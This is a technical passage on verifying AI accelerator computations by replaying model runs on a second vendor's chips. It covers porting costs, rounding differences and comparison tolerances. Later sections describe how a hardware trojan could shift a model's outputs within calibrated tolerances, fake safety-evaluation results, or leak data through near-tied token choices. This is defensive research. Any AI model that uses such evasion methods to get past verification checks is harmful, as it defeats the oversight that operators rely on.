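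A large model runs on several chips at once, so the port also has to cover the communication between them. AMD's communication library was at first half as fast as NVIDIA's. One reason was that a protocol wrote data in 128-byte blocks, which AMD's 64-byte cache lines split in two. A new protocol with 64-byte blocks doubled the speed of some operations, and together with other changes it brought the library within 10–15% of NVIDIA's speed.

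The wiring can also affect how engineers divide the model. NVIDIA's servers connect GPUs through a switch, so each GPU gets the full bandwidth however many take part. In AMD's MI300X servers, each pair of GPUs has its own link. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, give the bandwidth per GPU when *n* of them communicate as

(*n* − 1) × 64 gigabytes per second

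When all eight GPUs in a server exchange data, each gets about 450 gigabytes per second, but when only two do, each gets 64. The team therefore decided at first to split a calculation over all eight GPUs or not at all. An operator who had divided a model between pairs of NVIDIA GPUs would need to divide it differently on these servers.

The second chip may also lack a number format. The MI350X has no circuits for TF32, a shortened format that NVIDIA GPUs use for matrix multiplication, so Meta replaces each TF32 multiplication with three in BF16, a format with fewer digits. The usual way to do this is to split each number into a large part and a small remainder, *a* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *b* = *b*₁ + *b*₂, and calculate

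*ab* ≈ *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁

The missing product, *a*₂*b*₂, is too small to matter at TF32's precision. The extra work largely explains why one of Meta's models ran at only 82% of its B200 speed.

The second chip may not support the low-precision format that the first one uses. If the first runs a model in 8-bit numbers and the second supports only 16-bit ones, the second can usually represent the same parameters exactly, but they take up twice the memory. The intermediate results may also differ, because the first chip rounds some of them to 8 bits. The operator has to imitate that rounding in software or accept a wider tolerance when comparing results.

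### Efficiency and effort in documented ports

AMD's MI350X trained ten of Meta's production models at an average of 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, with individual models ranging from 82% to 130%. For one model, tuning the kernels and adjusting the model to AMD's larger memory made training 1.5 times faster than the directly translated version. For the models that Meta trains on both vendors' chips, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) differed by no more than 0.3%.

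These results are somewhat favourable to AMD. Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000 so that it can cool them with air, and some of the paper's authors work for AMD.

Zhang and colleagues do not give the cost or duration of the work, but their paper has 58 authors. Meta already had experience with AMD GPUs, having used them to run finished models since 2024. AI agents now do part of the porting by compiling the translated code, reading the error messages and making corrections until it works. They can also write replacements for missing libraries. On dozens of kernels, Meta's tuning agents succeeded more than 80% of the time and cut development time to about a tenth.

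A smaller company, Zyphra, worked with IBM and AMD to train a language model called ZAYA1 entirely on AMD hardware. The model has 8.3 billion parameters and uses 760 million of them for each token. It performed about as well as two established models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. Anthony and colleagues adapted an existing training program, wrote their own kernels for two operations and searched for the fastest matrix routine for each size of matrix. They also chose the model's dimensions to suit AMD's MI300X chip. They could do this because ZAYA1 was a new model rather than a port, but a checker replaying another chip's work would have to keep the original dimensions.

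In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used both vendors' chips in a single training job. Their first method passed data between the vendors' GPUs through the host processors' memory. A faster method moved data directly from GPU to GPU, and trained language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at up to 98% of the speed of an all-NVIDIA system. Like splitting traffic between vendors, joint training does not protect against trojans, because each GPU does a different part of the work.

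All three projects used AMD GPUs, so they are a poor guide to the cost of moving to a TPU, Trainium or Ascend chip. Zhang and colleagues expect their agents' methods to transfer to TPUs and Trainium with moderate effort, because both have a suitable kernel language and compiler. They have already transferred one method to Meta's own accelerator, where it made some kernels about ten times faster.

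A port for checking answers should be easier than a port for training. Recorded-token replay needs only the forward pass, so the engineers can leave out the kernels that calculate training updates and the software that synchronizes thousands of chips. The port also doesn't have to be fast, as long as it gives the right answers, because a slow port only makes each check more expensive.

The operator needs to test the port thoroughly, because the comparator cannot distinguish an ordinary software error from a trojan. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, compared image models run on a CPU, on a GPU and as compiled code, and 72% of 672 checks passed. Making the tolerance a thousand times wider raised the pass rate only from 71.4% to 73.8%, so rounding alone cannot explain most of the failures. In one case, two versions sorted candidate objects in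 an image differently, which changed the final selection until the sorting order was fixed. The study did not include a second vendor's chip, but an operator could use the same kind of test before relying on a port.

### Developers that already use several vendors

Some of the largest AI developers have already paid for this work. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026 it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity, adding a fourth chip family (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). According to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, Anthropic manages all four as a "single, fungible pool", which it says "took years and significant investment to build". Anthropic's 2025 incident report, covered in a later section, describes what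 can go wrong when the same model runs on several platforms.

Meta uses NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA accelerators. It runs finished models on hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs, and more than 60% of its production model types, weighted by resource use, are AMD-compatible. OpenAI is also diversifying its hardware. It has announced its own chips and, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Mint, intends to buy Google's.

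None of these companies gives hardware trojans as a reason for using several vendors. Meta wants lower costs, a more reliable supply and suitable hardware for each model. In its April statement, Anthropic also cited matching work to the best chips, along with performance and resilience, and it had earlier linked its TPU purchases to rapidly growing demand. The argument about price comes mainly from analysts. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy said that a customer who can move work between four platforms can negotiate better with NVIDIA. He also said that only the biggest AI companies have the resources to switch, and another analyst doubted that the effort is worthwhile for smaller ones.

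Porting a model to a second vendor for supply or price reasons also helps security, because the developer has then already paid for most of what a cross-vendor check needs. But a developer that drops a vendor when prices change also loses the check.

### Software as a shared layer

Porting is cheapest when both vendors' chips use as much of the same software as possible. But an attacker who controls that shared software can corrupt the computation on both chips without tampering with either one.

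For example, PyTorch can translate a model into kernels written in Triton, a language developed by OpenAI. Triton's compiler turns these kernels into an intermediate form, and separate back ends then produce machine code for NVIDIA or AMD chips. A malicious change in the AMD back end would affect only the AMD copy, so the comparator could detect it. But a change in PyTorch or the shared part of the compiler could alter the model before the paths divide. Both chips would then produce the same wrong answer, even if they worked correctly, and the comparator would find no difference.

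The Boeing 777's common Ada source probably creates the same weakness. HIP can carry errors across in a similar way. If a CUDA kernel contains a malicious instruction, AMD's tools may translate it along with the rest of the kernel.

AI agents that write kernels are another layer that the two vendors' systems might share. Meta's system, for example, writes and tunes kernels for NVIDIA, AMD and MTIA chips. If the same agent writes the kernels for both vendors' chips, it could make the same mistake in both, and an attacker who could influence the agent might put a flaw in both deliberately. The agent also runs on accelerators, perhaps the same ones the operator wants to check.

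The earlier estimate of *c*, the chance that an attacker can corrupt all the chips through a shared layer, did not include this software. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker has compromised the common framework and an 80% chance that such an attacker can make both copies fail in the same way. This adds 0.08 percentage points to *c*, more than any layer in that estimate, and raises the risk for two vendors from 0.21% to 0.29%.

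Software is easier to inspect than a chip. PyTorch and Triton are open source, so an operator can review changes, build the programs on separate machines and check that nobody has replaced the files. For the most important checks, a separate team could rewrite the model in another framework, such as JAX for the TPU, but it would have to do this for every new model. The rewrite would also create more harmless differences in the results for the operator to investigate.

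### A budget formula

The extra running cost, as a share of what the original work costs, is

*f* × *v* × *q*

where *f* is the share of the work that the operator checks, *v* is the second chip's cost relative to the first for the same work, and *q* is the cost of a replay relative to the original run. The examples below assume that *v* is 1.4 and *q* is 0.3.

Checking every answer then adds 1 × 1.4 × 0.3, or 42%, to the cost, and checking 5% of them adds 2.1%. If the second chip regenerated every answer instead of replaying it, *q* would be 1 and the extra cost would be 140%.

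*v* depends on both price and speed. A second chip that costs the same per hour but runs at 71% of the speed gives a *v* of 1.4. Meta's average result would give about 1.0 at equal prices, and Meta reports that the MI350X costs it less overall than the B200. An untuned port could be much worse. One that ran 1.5 times slower than the tuned port would raise *v* from 1.4 to 2.1.

The value of *q* depends on the type of request. In the earlier calculations, 0.3 was realistic for short prompts with long answers, but replaying the average OpenRouter request cost 53% to 83% as much as the original run. With *q* at 0.7, checking everything would add 98%, and checking 5% would add 4.9%.

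Porting the model adds a fixed cost, assumed here to be $10 million a year, which would pay for 20 engineers at $500,000 each, including overheads. The cost recurs because new models need new kernels and both vendors keep changing their software. The following table shows the total for two developers.

| What the developer repeats | $20 million a year on compute | $1 billion a year on compute |
|---|---|---|
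| Replay of 5% | $10.4 million (52%) | $31 million (3.1%) |
| Replay of everything | $18.4 million (92%) | $430 million (43%) |
| Full regeneration of everything | $38 million (190%) | $1.41 billion (141%) |

The port accounts for almost all of the smaller developer's cost of checking 5% of its answers. Checking fewer answers would save almost nothing, so the developer needs a cheaper port. If it uses a standard model with few custom kernels, one engineer might get a slow version working for $500,000 a year. With *v* at 2.1, replaying 5% would cost another $630,000. The total would be about $1.1 million, which would reduce the cost from 52% of the developer's compute spending to 6%.

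The larger developer has more reason to tune the port. At *v* = 2.1, replaying 5% would cost $31.5 million a year, compared with $21 million after tuning. The $10.5 million saved is about equal to the assumed cost of the port. If the developer checked everything, tuning would save $210 million a year.

The fixed cost of porting is small for a leading developer such as Anthropic. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of this went on serving customers. At the assumed values, replaying 5% of the customer-serving work would have cost at most about $63 million in those six months, or 0.7% of the total bill. The assumed porting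 cost would have added $5 million over the same period, and Anthropic has already built most of what that money would pay for.

The formula leaves out what the chips could have earned. Anthropic's revenue in the same period was $16.3 billion. If it had no spare chips and served 2% fewer requests to make room for the checks, it could have lost up to about $330 million in sales. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a developer can run many checks when demand is low.

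An operator may also change the first chip's software to make its results easier to reproduce, but any slowdown affects all the work, including the part nobody checks. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for kernels whose results do not depend on how many requests the GPU processes together. Making up for that loss would take 25% more chips, which costs far more than replaying 5% of the answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims minimal overhead for its own version, so the slowdown may depend heavily on how well engineers write the kernels.

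### Choosing what to check

Checking every answer from a general chat service is hard to justify at these prices, particularly when nobody has documented a trojan in a data-centre accelerator. Checking is easier to justify where a wrong answer could do great harm and there is little computation to check.

Safety evaluations meet both conditions. Developers run them to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly, and use the results to decide whether to release it. Suppose a developer that spends $1 billion a year on compute uses $5 million of it for evaluations. Replaying all of them would cost $2.1 million, and generating all the answers again would cost $7 million. The developer can also wait for the comparison, because no user is waiting for a reply.

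An attacker might have good reason to target these tests, since a trojan that changed a model's answers to known test questions could make a dangerous model look safe. The developer should therefore repeat the whole evaluation instead of a sample. Full regeneration may be worth the extra $4.9 million, because two trojans would then have to produce matching answers independently. The second chip can show that the first one ran the model correctly, but not that the test questions were good.

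For individual decisions, the operator can compare the price of a check with the loss it might prevent. If a request costs 2 cents to run, replaying it costs 0.84 cents with the values above. If a wrong answer would cause a loss of $1 million, the check pays for itself when the chance of a corrupted answer exceeds about one in 120 million, assuming the comparator would catch it. If the loss is only one cent, as it might be for a film recommendation, the chance would have to exceed 84%.

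The fixed cost of porting can reverse this result. At a risk of one in a million, checking a $1 million decision prevents an expected loss of $1. An operator would need to check about ten million such decisions a year to recover the cost of a $10 million port. Banks, hospitals and government agencies would therefore do better to share a port or buy the service from a cloud company that already runs the model on two vendors' chips. They could then pay only for the requests they want to check, although the cloud company would be a shared layer.

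The case for using a second vendor is strongest for rival states that want to verify an agreement about AI. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for verifying such agreements already rely on repeating computations. In Cankaya's paper on exact verification, one side reruns some of the computations that the other reports. The paper assumes an opponent that will exploit any gap but follows the rules when it is likely to be caught.

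The verifying side does not need to check every request, because an opponent who breaks the agreement on a large scale leaves many wrong reports to find. At 2 cents per request and the same replay cost as before, 3,200 checks a day would cost about $27, or roughly $10,000 a year. The port would cost a thousand times as much, about $10 million a year. A Chinese verifier replaying American workloads on Ascend chips, for example, would need a CANN version of every model it checked. That is still little money for a state, and much less than building a trusted accelerator industry would cost.

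The verifier could avoid porting to a second accelerator by using Cankaya's method of imitating an NVIDIA GPU on ordinary processors. The verifier would need an exact record of the GPU type, the software versions, the model and how the operator split it across chips, and how many requests the GPU processed together. Cankaya considers this practical because only the last item changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one number per pass. Instead of porting each model, engineers would then have to imitate each type of chip and its kernels.

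Money would probably not decide whether the states adopted such a system. To replay the other side's computation, each side would need access to the other's model and data. The shared data centre proposed in 2025 would still need hardware that both sides could trust. Installing chips from each side's suppliers there and requiring their results to match might help both sides trust the hardware, but each would still worry that the other's chips could leak its model.

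## Comparing results from chips that round differently

A model run on two vendors' chips will give slightly different results on each, even if neither chip is faulty or contains a trojan. Accelerators store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and drop the rest. The differences arise because the chips round at different points in a calculation. The comparator therefore needs a way to tell rounding differences from tampering. The operator can set a tolerance, make both chips do the arithmetic in the same order, or imitate one chip's arithmetic exactly on another processor.

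### Why correct chips disagree

The order of addition causes much of the difference. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Near that value, FP16 can represent only multiples of 32. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 gives two different results:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

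In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

Each number that a language model calculates in a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, which an accelerator splits into parts and calculates in parallel. The circuits that multiply matrices, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, fix the order of addition within the smallest parts. Badash and colleagues worked out this order by feeding the circuits carefully chosen numbers. For a group of 16 FP16 products, the A100 adds the first eight to the running total, then the other eight. The newer H100 adds all 16 to the running total in one step. Before adding, both chips line up the numbers with the largest one and cut off the digits that do not fit, instead of rounding to the nearest value. The A100 keeps 24 binary digits and the H100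 keeps 25.

These details are enough to make the two chips return different results. Suppose the first two products are 1 and −1, the ninth is 2^−28 (about four billionths), and everything else is zero. The A100 cancels the first two products before it reaches the ninth, so it should return 2^−28. The H100 aligns the ninth product with the 1, truncates it to zero, and returns 0.

Software decides the order of additions above this level. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng et al., 2026) describes how each thread adds the numbers it holds, the threads in each group combine their totals, and the groups then combine theirs. Changing the number of threads can change the order at any of these stages. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel based on the dimensions of the matrices, using rules that NVIDIA does not publish. The number of requests processed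 together changes these dimensions. In Cankaya's tests, the number of requests stopped affecting rounding for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the content of the other requests never affected it.

Chips also approximate some functions. NVIDIA GPUs calculate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots using tables built into the chip, and Cankaya found that the results can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last digit. Another vendor's approximation will probably have different errors.

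Default settings can matter more than any of this. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) points out that Google's XLA software can run the same matrix multiplication in FP32, a 32-bit format, at three different precisions depending on the chip. By default, a TPU first rounds the numbers to BF16, which has 8 significant binary digits. An NVIDIA GPU rounds them to TF32, which has 11, and an ordinary processor keeps all 24. The largest rounding error per number is about 0.4% in BF16, 0.05% in TF32 and 0.000006% in FP32. An operator should set the precision explicitly on both chips before measuring how much their results differ.

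### How large the differences are

Cankaya ran a 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on seven NVIDIA products. He measured the distance between the hidden states from different products. Hidden states are the activations that pass from one layer to the next. Ten runs on the same product always produced identical hidden states.

| Pair of NVIDIA GPUs | Distance between hidden states |
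|---|---|
| Two versions of the A100 | 0 |
| H100 and H200 | 0 |
| A100 and L40S | 0.450 |
| A100 and A40 | 0.496 |
| A100 and H100 | 0.526 |
| A40 and L40S | 0.576 |

Chips from the same generation can give different results. The A100 and A40 are both from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, yet their results differ almost as much as those of the A100 and H100. The chips that matched exactly share a more specific version number, which NVIDIA calls compute capability. Badash and colleagues found that chips of the L40S's generation add products in the same way as the A100, so the difference between the L40S and A100 results probably comes from the choice of kernel or the approximated functions.

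The distances are absolute, so they are hard to interpret without knowing how large the hidden states are. Cankaya reports that updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 on an A100 changed the hidden states by 1–5%. An operator who updates one side's software may therefore have to set the tolerance again.

Differences between chips can hide other changes. When Cankaya replayed A100 work on an H100, switching between two 4-bit formats for the model's parameters changed the results about 27 times as much as the change of chip did, so the comparator could easily detect it. But changing the number of requests processed together had about the same effect as the change of chip alone, so it was undetectable. A trojan that changed the results that little would also be undetectable.

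Pazienza's study is the broadest comparison across types of chip. It used AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the 3D structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. For each random seed, the model produces five candidate structures and ranks them by a confidence score. Pazienza ran the same inputs and seeds on two generations of TPU, three NVIDIA GPUs and an Intel processor, and counted how often the top-ranked candidate differed between chips.

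| Change | Predictions with a different top candidate |
|---|---|
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% |
| TPU v6e to NVIDIA L4 | 20.7% |
| NVIDIA H100 to A100 | 20.7% |
| NVIDIA L4 to Intel processor | 19.2% |
| TPU v6e to Intel processor | 15.8% |
| Same L4, program compiled again | 7.3% |
| Same TPU, program compiled again | 0% |

The structures themselves barely changed. Between the two TPUs, the molecule bound to the protein moved by a median of 0.0165 ångströms, about a tenth as far as it moved with a new seed. The top-ranked candidate switched between correct and incorrect in only 3.7% of predictions. The ranking changed so often because the top two candidates usually had almost the same score. The median gap was 0.0012, and moving to another chip typically shifted a score by 0.0003 to 0.0006.

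A comparator that checked only which candidate came first would therefore raise a false alarm on about one prediction in five. Comparing each candidate's structure with its counterpart from the other chip would cause far fewer false alarms, but would not eliminate them. Between the two TPUs, 13 of 1,425 pairs of structures differed by at least 2 ångströms, a much larger difference than rounding usually causes.

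Neither Cankaya nor Pazienza compared a language model on chips from two vendors, and neither tested an AMD GPU. Meta's training losses on AMD and NVIDIA hardware agreed within 0.3%, but an average over a whole training run is weak evidence about a single answer. The differences could be large. In measurements cited by Yang and colleagues, the number of GPUs, their generation and the batch size changed one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. An operator who wants to compare an NVIDIA GPU with a TPU first has to measure how much results from that pair differ.

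### How a small difference becomes a different word

Suppose a language model's next word is either "approve" or "reject". One chip computes a probability of 60.0% for "approve", and the other computes 60.2%. Both use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each picks "approve" if the number is below its own probability. They pick different words only if the number falls between 0.600 and 0.602, which happens on average once in 500 draws.

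That sounds rare, but an answer has many tokens. If each of 600 tokens carried the same risk, the chance of at least one different word would be

1 − 0.998^600 ≈ 70%

Recorded-token replay keeps a word that differs because of rounding from changing the rest of the text, but the comparator still has to detect that the top candidates for that word had nearly equal scores.

Chips that round differently can choose different tokens even if the software always picks the one with the highest score. If the software stores scores in BF16, values between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125. Two tokens with scores 0.01 apart may then tie on one chip and differ by 0.125 on another.

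### Tolerances from worst-case bounds

Two papers give limits on how much rounding can change a sum. Let *u* be the largest relative error from one rounding, which is 2^−24 or about 6 × 10^−8 for FP32. *DTX* (Shashank, 2026) gives a limit for adding *K* numbers in sequence and a limit for adding them in a balanced tree, where the chip adds pairs of numbers, then pairs of those sums, and so on. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a probabilistic limit for adding them in sequence, which holds with at least 99.93% confidence. All three limits are fractions of the sum of the numbers' absolute values.

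| Order of addition | Limit | For 4,096 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, worst case | (*K* − 1)*u* | 2.4 × 10^−4 |
| Sequential, probabilistic | about 4*u*√*K* | 1.5 × 10^−5 |
| Balanced tree, worst case | *u* log₂*K* | 7 × 10^−7 |

The tree sum has a much lower error limit because each number passes through only 12 additions, while the first number in the sequential sum passes through 4,095. If two chips add in different orders, one result can be too high and the other too low, so the tolerance for comparing them has to be the sum of both limits.

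In practice, storing the result often introduces more rounding error than the addition does. Many models add in FP32 but store each result in BF16, which can change it by up to 0.39%. If all the numbers have the same sign, this is 16 times the error limit for sequential addition and more than 5,000 times the limit for tree addition. These ratios shrink if positive and negative numbers largely cancel, because the result is then much smaller than the numbers being added.

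Storing results in BF16 can also magnify a tiny difference. The values 1 and 1.0078125 are neighbours in BF16, and the rounding boundary between them is 1.00390625. If one chip calculates 1.0039061 and another calculates 1.0039064, the first stores 1 and the second stores 1.0078125. Rounding has increased the difference from 0.0000003 to 0.0078125, or almost 0.8%. Most results are not close enough to a boundary for this to happen, so two chips may agree exactly on many stored values and differ by a whole step on others.

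In an extreme case from Cankaya's results, two matrix libraries on the same L40 GPU disagreed on about 37% of the stored results of one multiplication, typically by one or two steps. Such a high share would be surprising if only the order of FP32 additions differed. One library may also have rounded partial sums to BF16, though Cankaya does not identify the cause.

Shashank, an independent researcher, used limits of this kind to check a simulated accelerator against a calculation in 64-bit numbers. The relative tolerance is a base value multiplied by 1 + log₂(*K*)/8. For *K* = 4,096 numbers, this gives 0.00024% for results stored in FP32 and about 2% for results stored in BF16. The check still caught a test program that fed an already rounded BF16 result into another multiplication, producing an error 5,340 times the tolerance. The accelerator has not been manufactured, so these tests do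 not show how well the limits fit real chips.

Another problem with applying worst-case limits to real accelerators is that Yao and colleagues assume the hardware rounds to the nearest value, but the tensor cores that Badash and colleagues examined drop the extra digits. Dropping digits can double the error of a single step. It also always moves a number towards zero, so the errors are less likely to cancel, and the probabilistic limit requires them to cancel. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using FP32 and disabling TF32. An operator who runs a BF16 model on tensor cores would need different limits.

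### Tolerances from measurement

Worst-case limits are usually far wider than the differences that occur, so Yao and colleagues also measured those differences. Their system, TAO, is meant to let customers check neural networks run by an outside provider. It works separately on each operator, meaning one step of the model such as a matrix multiplication:

1. Run 50 typical inputs on several types of GPU and record every operator's output.
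2. Calculate the absolute and relative differences between each pair of GPUs.
3. Sort the differences for each operator and note the values at fixed percentiles, from the smallest 1% to the maximum.
4. Take the highest value at each percentile across all inputs and pairs, and multiply it by three as a safety margin.

The limits on the percentiles restrict how many large differences an operator's output may contain, and the limit on the maximum can catch a single unusual value that would barely change the average.

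The team calibrated TAO on NVIDIA's A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 6000 GPUs. For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case limits and did not grow steadily from the first layer to the last. TAO raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary inputs.

Zero false alarms in 1,000 tests is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, an operator who checks a million requests a day would have to investigate about 3,000 false alarms daily. The test also covered only one vendor's chips. A wider range of hardware would probably need wider tolerances, so an operator should calibrate each pair of chips separately rather than use one tolerance for all.

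TAO added 0.3% to the time Qwen3-8B took to respond. This figure covers only the settings that make the GPU's software repeatable. It excludes the slowdown from FP32, which Yao and colleagues used in all their experiments. Most operators run language models in shorter formats because these are much faster, so adopting the same set-up would increase their response times by far more than 0.3%.

If an always-on trojan slightly distorts every result from one chip, the calibration measurements will include the distortion, and the comparator will treat it as normal. A trojan that stays inactive until triggered does not affect the calibration. To guard against always-on trojans, the operator can compare both chips' results with a slow, high-precision calculation on an ordinary processor, as Shashank did with the simulated accelerator. If one chip's results are consistently much further from that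 reference than its number formats can explain, the operator should investigate before setting a tolerance.

### What a trojan could do within the tolerance

Yao and colleagues tested how much an attacker could achieve without exceeding the tolerance. Their attacker knew the model, the input and all the limits, and could change the output of every operator. For each input, an optimisation program searched for the combination of small changes that would push the model furthest towards a chosen wrong answer.

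| Limit on the changes | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured tolerance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Measured tolerance, three times wider | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic worst-case limit | 0% | 0% | up to 2.4% |
| Strict worst-case limit | up to 58.6% | 0% | up to 12.6% |

The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded. They are much lower with measured tolerances, but the test was easier for the defender than it looks. The researchers divided all possible wrong tokens into five groups by how far their scores were from the top token's, and picked one at random from each group. Even the closest group contains a fifth of all tokens, and for Qwen3-8B the tokens picked from it started on average about 18 points behind the top one. A real attacker would more likely choose an input where the wrong token is already a close second.

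The failed attacks show how far such an attacker could shift the scores while staying within the measured tolerance. In the closest group, they narrowed the gap between the two tokens' scores by an average of 0.77 points. This multiplies the odds of the wrong token by *e*^0.77, or about 2.2, because the odds depend exponentially on the gap. If "approve" and "reject" were equally likely, the attacker could raise the chance of "approve" from 50% to 68%. If the software always chose the top token, the attacker could reverse the choice whenever the gap was less than about 0.77.

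This would be harder for a hardware trojan than it was for the optimisation program. The program calculated a new set of changes for every input and could adjust every step of the model. A small circuit has to use a fixed rule, and most fixed changes would push the scores in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. The traffic-sign trojan made large changes to a few parameters, which a calibrated comparator would probably detect. But an attacker who knows the model could prepare small changes in advance that favour one kind of answer. Nobody appears to have tested this against a calibrated tolerance.

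The comparator could detect a trojan that steadily favours one answer by averaging the differences between chips, keeping the sign of each. Ordinary rounding should favour "approve" about as often as "reject", apart from a small constant bias that the operator can measure. Suppose rounding shifts the gap between the scores for the two answers by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average over 10,000 decisions should then be within about 0.0004 of its normal value in 95% of cases, so a steady shift of 0.005 would be obvious. This works only if the trojan acts often, because one that changed ten decisions a year would not produce enough data.

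A trojan could also leak information when two words score so closely that the comparison accepts either. If it chose between them according to a secret bit, every answer could pass the comparison and still carry part of a message. With six such choices per answer, a million answers would carry 6 million bits, or 750 kilobytes. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit the capacity of this hidden channel but cannot reduce it to zero.

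For important decisions, the operator can refuse to act on close calls. If the scores for "approve" and "reject" differ by less than the tolerance, the software could send the case to a person. Pazienza tried a similar rule with AlphaFold 3, declaring a tie if the two best scores were at most 0.001 apart. This reduced disagreements between chips to 3–6% of predictions, but the rule declared a tie in 54% of predictions. The rule would be more practical for a task where close calls are rare.

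### Making all chips use the same order

If both chips did the same roundings in the same order, the comparator could treat any difference as an error. Matching the roundings is much easier on one type of chip than across several.

Yang and colleagues changed Triton's compiler so that it always adds numbers in a balanced tree. In tests on NVIDIA's H100 and GB300, 19 of 27 kernels stayed within 10% of the unrestricted version's speed, and some were faster. They also reconstructed the order that cuBLAS uses and wrote Triton kernels that matched its results exactly on three NVIDIA products, except where a bug they found in cuBLAS affected the results. Other methods are slower. Intel warns that its mathematics library can run at less than half speed when restricted to a fixed set of instructions.

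Matrix circuits make results hard to match across vendors, because software cannot change the order in which these circuits add numbers. That order differs even between Nvidia's A100 and H100. To get identical results, both chips would have to use their general-purpose circuits instead, which follow a common standard for basic arithmetic. The slowdown could be severe, since Badash and colleagues report that tensor cores, Nvidia's matrix circuits, are at least ten times faster for some calculations. A TPU depends even more on its matrix circuits than a GPU does.

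Badash and colleagues warn that enforcing repeatable arithmetic often slows computation considerably, citing Verde, a 2025 system for checking outsourced machine learning. Verde's library, RepOps, fixes the order of floating-point operations in software so that different hardware can produce the same bits. Another library, RepDL, does the same for CPUs and GPUs.

The slowdown would affect unchecked requests too. Rerunning only the sampled requests in a slow, repeatable mode on both chips might avoid this, but the rerun could miss a trojan in the matrix circuits if only the original run used them. The operator would also have to compare the original answer with the slow one, and that comparison would need a tolerance.

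Integer arithmetic partly avoids this problem, because integers add up to the same total in any order, provided that the total fits in the available space. A product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so 4,096 of them add up to at most about 67 million, far below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. Two vendors' chips should therefore produce identical results for the matrix multiplications of a model that uses 8-bit integers for both its parameters and its activations. The remaining steps, such as exponentials and the conversion back to fractions, would still need a common method or a tolerance. Yang and colleagues also describe the Ozaki scheme, which splits floating-point numbers into 8-bit integers and multiplies those exactly, but takes several times as much computation.

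Higher precision can bring different chips' results closer together without forcing the chips to use the same order of operations. Pazienza ran the main part of AlphaFold 3 in FP32 with the most precise matrix multiplication, which took about 50% longer. The top candidate then differed in only 0.3% to 2.0% of predictions for every pair of the five accelerators. With either change alone, the TPU v6e and the L4 still disagreed on about 20% of predictions, so raising the precision of only part of the calculation may not help. The results were still not bit-exact even with both changes, but closer results could allow a narrower tolerance, which would leave less room for a trojan.

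### Imitating one chip on another processor

Emulation makes it possible to compare results from different hardware exactly, without changing the first chip's software. Cankaya's program for reproducing GPU results on an ordinary processor is one example.

Badash and colleagues built such a program for the matrix multiplications of three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. It matched the real chips in all of 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, but they have not yet connected it to a complete model. Cankaya's emulator has reproduced every stored value in a full pass through Qwen3-4B on an A100, for prompts of 32 and 250 tokens. Its main remaining gap on the tested GPUs is short inputs on the H100, where cuBLAS sometimes uses kernels whose order of operations Cankaya has not reconstructed. In one test with a 100-token input, about 38% of the results of one multiplication differed for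 this reason.

Speed is the main obstacle. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, the program by Badash and colleagues took 40.6 to 52.5 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, depending on the number format and the GPU it imitated. This multiplication requires about 137 billion arithmetic operations, so the program performed roughly 2.7 billion per second. The table uses this speed to estimate how long the matrix multiplications in two requests would take.

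| Request | Arithmetic operations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, 8 billion parameters per token | 16 trillion | 1.6 hours |
| 6,000 tokens, 100 billion parameters per token | 1.2 quadrillion | 5 days |

Checking 3,200 of the larger requests a day would therefore need about 16,000 such processors. Cankaya estimated that the same work would need at least 30 large server processors. The estimates differ so much because Cankaya started from a server processor's peak speed, whereas Badash and colleagues timed a program that they had not yet optimised. The number actually needed will depend on how close a well-written emulator can get to the peak speed, which neither paper measures.

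A faster option would be to run the emulator on another vendor's accelerator. Badash and colleagues suggest writing a version that uses a GPU's integer circuits, which would avoid the GPU's own floating-point rounding. Running it on an AMD GPU would let the operator check an NVIDIA chip's results exactly, without the long wait for an ordinary processor. Nobody has reported building this.

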